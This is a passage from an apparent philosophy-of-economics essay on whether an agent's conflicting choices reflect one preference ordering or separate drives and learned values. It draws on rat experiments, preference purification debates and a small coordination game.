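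Guala defends a different kind of summary, in which a single preference can describe choices that have different causes. In Guala's example, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. He refused once because of a gut feeling, once because he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the last time out of habit. Guala thinks we can correctly say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza in all three cases.

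This works as long as the different causes lead to the same choice. But an anti-nausea drug might remove the gut feeling and leave the habit. If Tony learned that something else had made him ill, he might decide to eat the pizza and still feel sick at the sight of it. Guala accepts that anyone who wants to change an agent's preferences has to know what produces them. He gives the example of a hiring committee that votes on three candidates in pairs and, as a result, ranks them in a circle. To get a consistent ranking, the committee has to change its voting rules, and describing the candidates differently won't help.

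The full rat is a harder case for this approach than Tony, because the rat's two responses conflict before anyone intervenes, while Tony's three refusals all suggest the same preference.

### What kind of thing is a preference?

Whether a single ordering is enough also depends on what we want preferences to be. On the behavioural view, preferring tea to coffee means choosing tea, or being disposed to, when both are available. Thoma defends this view because people choose in many ways, including from habit, on impulse and after long thought. Researchers also apply decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns in choice, the same model can cover all these cases.

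She also argues that treating preferences as mental states leads to implausible claims about what people have in mind. Someone who makes coffee half asleep may be thinking only of how good it will taste, and may never have compared coffee with tea on a morning when she has no meeting and isn't late. Yet her choices may be consistent only if we describe them in that much detail.

Dietrich and List defend the opposite view, mentalism, on which preferences are real mental states. They argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists do with electrons. The best theories of economic choice require preferences, so economists should accept that preferences exist unless they have reason to doubt the theories. Economists mainly observe choices, but they can use them to learn about mental states, just as archaeologists study old pots to learn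 how people lived.

But Dietrich and List's argument supports believing in whatever states the best theory contains, and those states may not form a single ordering. They reject the "maximization dogma", the assumption that a theory of choice must describe agents as maximising one function. If the best explanation of the rat's behaviour requires both drives and learned values, their argument gives us reason to believe in both.

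Guala rejects both views. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and have different causes in different agents. He attributes preferences to mice and crabs because their behaviour changes systematically with what they stand to gain or lose. For example, hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala's view allows the full rat to have one preference about pellets at the lever and another at the magazine, but it doesn't explain the difference.

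Chater denies that people have settled underlying desires, so he would reject the search for the right ordering. The experiment with the anti-nausea drug ondansetron is some evidence against extending his view to rats, because the rats seemed to rely on values they had stored earlier. But his view could still hold for people, who may have no settled attitude to risk, for example, even if rats have a settled value for sucrose.

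The behavioural view can be combined with two motivational systems. Thoma thinks that we explain people's choices by inferring more general attitudes from them, such as a liking for coffee. Someone who shares her view could describe the rat's choices with a very detailed preference ordering, and then infer from it that drives and learned values control different responses.

### Two systems that usually agree

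The remaining option is to model drives and learned preferences separately and add a link between them. In the simplest version, the learned value of the food controls the lever and the current drive controls the magazine. When the rat eats the food, it learns the value that the food has in its present state. The model then predicts how much the rat will do each action:

| What has happened to the rat | Lever | Magazine |
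|---|---|---|
| trained hungry, still hungry | high | high |
| trained hungry, now full | high | low |
| trained hungry, has since eaten the food while full | low | low |
| trained full, now hungry | low | high |
| trained full, has since eaten the food while hungry | high | high |

This model fits Balleine's results for changes in both directions. Someone who had seen only the rats that went from hungry to full could have used it to predict the opposite case, and the prediction could have turned out wrong. The model also helps with planning interventions, because it implies that letting the rat taste the food will change its behaviour at the lever but not at the magazine.

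The drawback of a two-system model is that it needs further rules for which system controls a response, because pressing follows hunger directly when there is no flap, and long training can weaken the effect of tasting. If we reassign a response from one system to the other after every surprising result, the model will be as hard to refute as one that keeps adding finer options. So we need evidence about which system controls a response before we look at how the response changes with hunger.

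We also have to explain why the two systems usually agree, which is the interface problem. In *An Interface Problem*, Butterfill counts two motivational states as matching in a context if the actions they would cause are not too different. In the table, drive and preference match whenever the rat has previously eaten the food in the state it is now in, so incentive learning explains much of the agreement.

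It isn't always clear what counts as "too different". Hunger might draw someone to the bread on the table when they would prefer to cook soup, though either would satisfy the hunger. Whether the drive and the preference match depends on how finely we describe the actions, so the problem of describing options also arises with two systems.

An animal may need learned preferences even though they mostly agree with its basic drives. Dickinson and Balleine, whom Butterfill quotes, think that learning frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation". For example, someone who has just had lunch can still shop for dinner. But an animal that relies on learned preferences also risks acting on a value that is out of date.

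### Recovering a person's true preferences

Advisers and governments that want to respect people's preferences need to know which ones to respect when a person's choices conflict. Many behavioural economists try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They call it preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports a version of the approach.

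Purification gives a sensible answer in Dickinson's case, because he would presumably have stayed at home if he had known how melon would now taste to him. But it is unclear how much to correct, even here. If the wine had made him ill, his aversion to melon was a kind of mistake too. Learning this would not have made the melon taste better, so he would still have had reason to avoid it, but he might also have wanted to lose the aversion.

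The snack experiment is a harder case. Infante and colleagues accept that it seems irrational for people's present hunger to affect what they order for the next week. But this doesn't show that the hungry people wanted too much chocolate, since the full people may have wanted too little.

Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, explains the effect by attention. A hungry person pays more attention to how filling and tasty the chocolate is, and less to the advantages of the apple. To find the person's true preference, we would have to know how much attention each feature deserves. Equal attention can't be the standard, because we would first have to decide whether, for example, health and slimness count as one feature or two. We also can't define the right amount of attention as whatever leads to the true preference, since the true preference is what we are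 trying to find. Sugden concludes that attention explains the choice and that a hidden true preference adds nothing to the explanation.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, an ordinary man who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings but perfect information, reasoning ability and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be, but there may be no correct way to weigh pleasure against health. If reasoning doesn't settle the question, he can follow his inclination without making a mistake, so his choice can depend on the display, as Joe's does.

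A defender could insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would have no reason to think that Joe had it all along. Infante and colleagues compare this with what happened to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory. Savage found that his own choices between some gambles violated his axioms, and he changed one of those choices after describing the gambles differently. He could accept the resulting preferences, but this doesn't show that they were what he had really preferred before.

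Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious method, which Infante and colleagues also discuss. It sets aside choices that people made when they had trouble paying attention, processing information or carrying out their plans, and ranks two options only if the remaining choices agree. This avoids inventing a preference, but it may not give any advice about the snacks. Unless we have a reason to distrust the choices of hungry people more than those of full people, we have to keep both, and the method leaves chocolate and fruit unranked.

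The goal-directed system may not be the rational part of the person, with drives and habits as the source of error. Infante and colleagues doubt that slow, reflective thinking can produce coherent preferences by itself. They think it evolved later than the automatic processes and may depend on them. The rat experiments support this doubt. A rat learns what food is worth from its own reaction when it eats, and that reaction depends on its drives. When a full rat's two responses conflict, the goal-directed one relies on the out-of-date value, so if we treated that system as the rat's true self, we would conclude that the full rat truly wants more pellets.

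The objection doesn't rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because almost everyone would rather pay less. Sugden proposes giving people opportunities instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. In the snack experiment, this would mean letting people choose again on the day. His proposal is harder to apply to people who enter a locked clinic, because they are trying to give up an opportunity.

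### A game with two sets of payoffs

The choice between preferences and drives also matters for predicting how people respond to each other. Suppose Anna has recently become averse to melon but hasn't discovered this yet. She can walk to a melon stall or a bakery. Ben sells coffee from a cart and can park at either place. He earns 1 if he parks where Anna goes and nothing otherwise.

Anna's learned preferences give melon a value of 3 and bread a value of 2. If we base her payoffs on her drives, bread is still worth 2 but melon is worth 0. In each cell, the first number is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's.

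| | Payoffs from preferences: Ben at stall | Payoffs from preferences: Ben at bakery | Payoffs from drives: Ben at stall | Payoffs from drives: Ben at bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at stall | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Anna at bakery | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. If the payoffs come from preferences, Anna does better at the stall wherever Ben parks, and the only equilibrium has both of them at the stall. If the payoffs come from drives, the only equilibrium has both at the bakery.

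If Anna is like Dickinson, she will walk to the stall, so Ben should use her preferences to decide where to park. The melon seller, however, earns money only if she still wants the melon when she sees it. If he uses only her preferences, he will cut a melon she won't buy, and if he uses only her drives, he won't expect her to come. He should predict her walk from her preferences and her reaction at the stall from her aversion, and have some bread to sell her.
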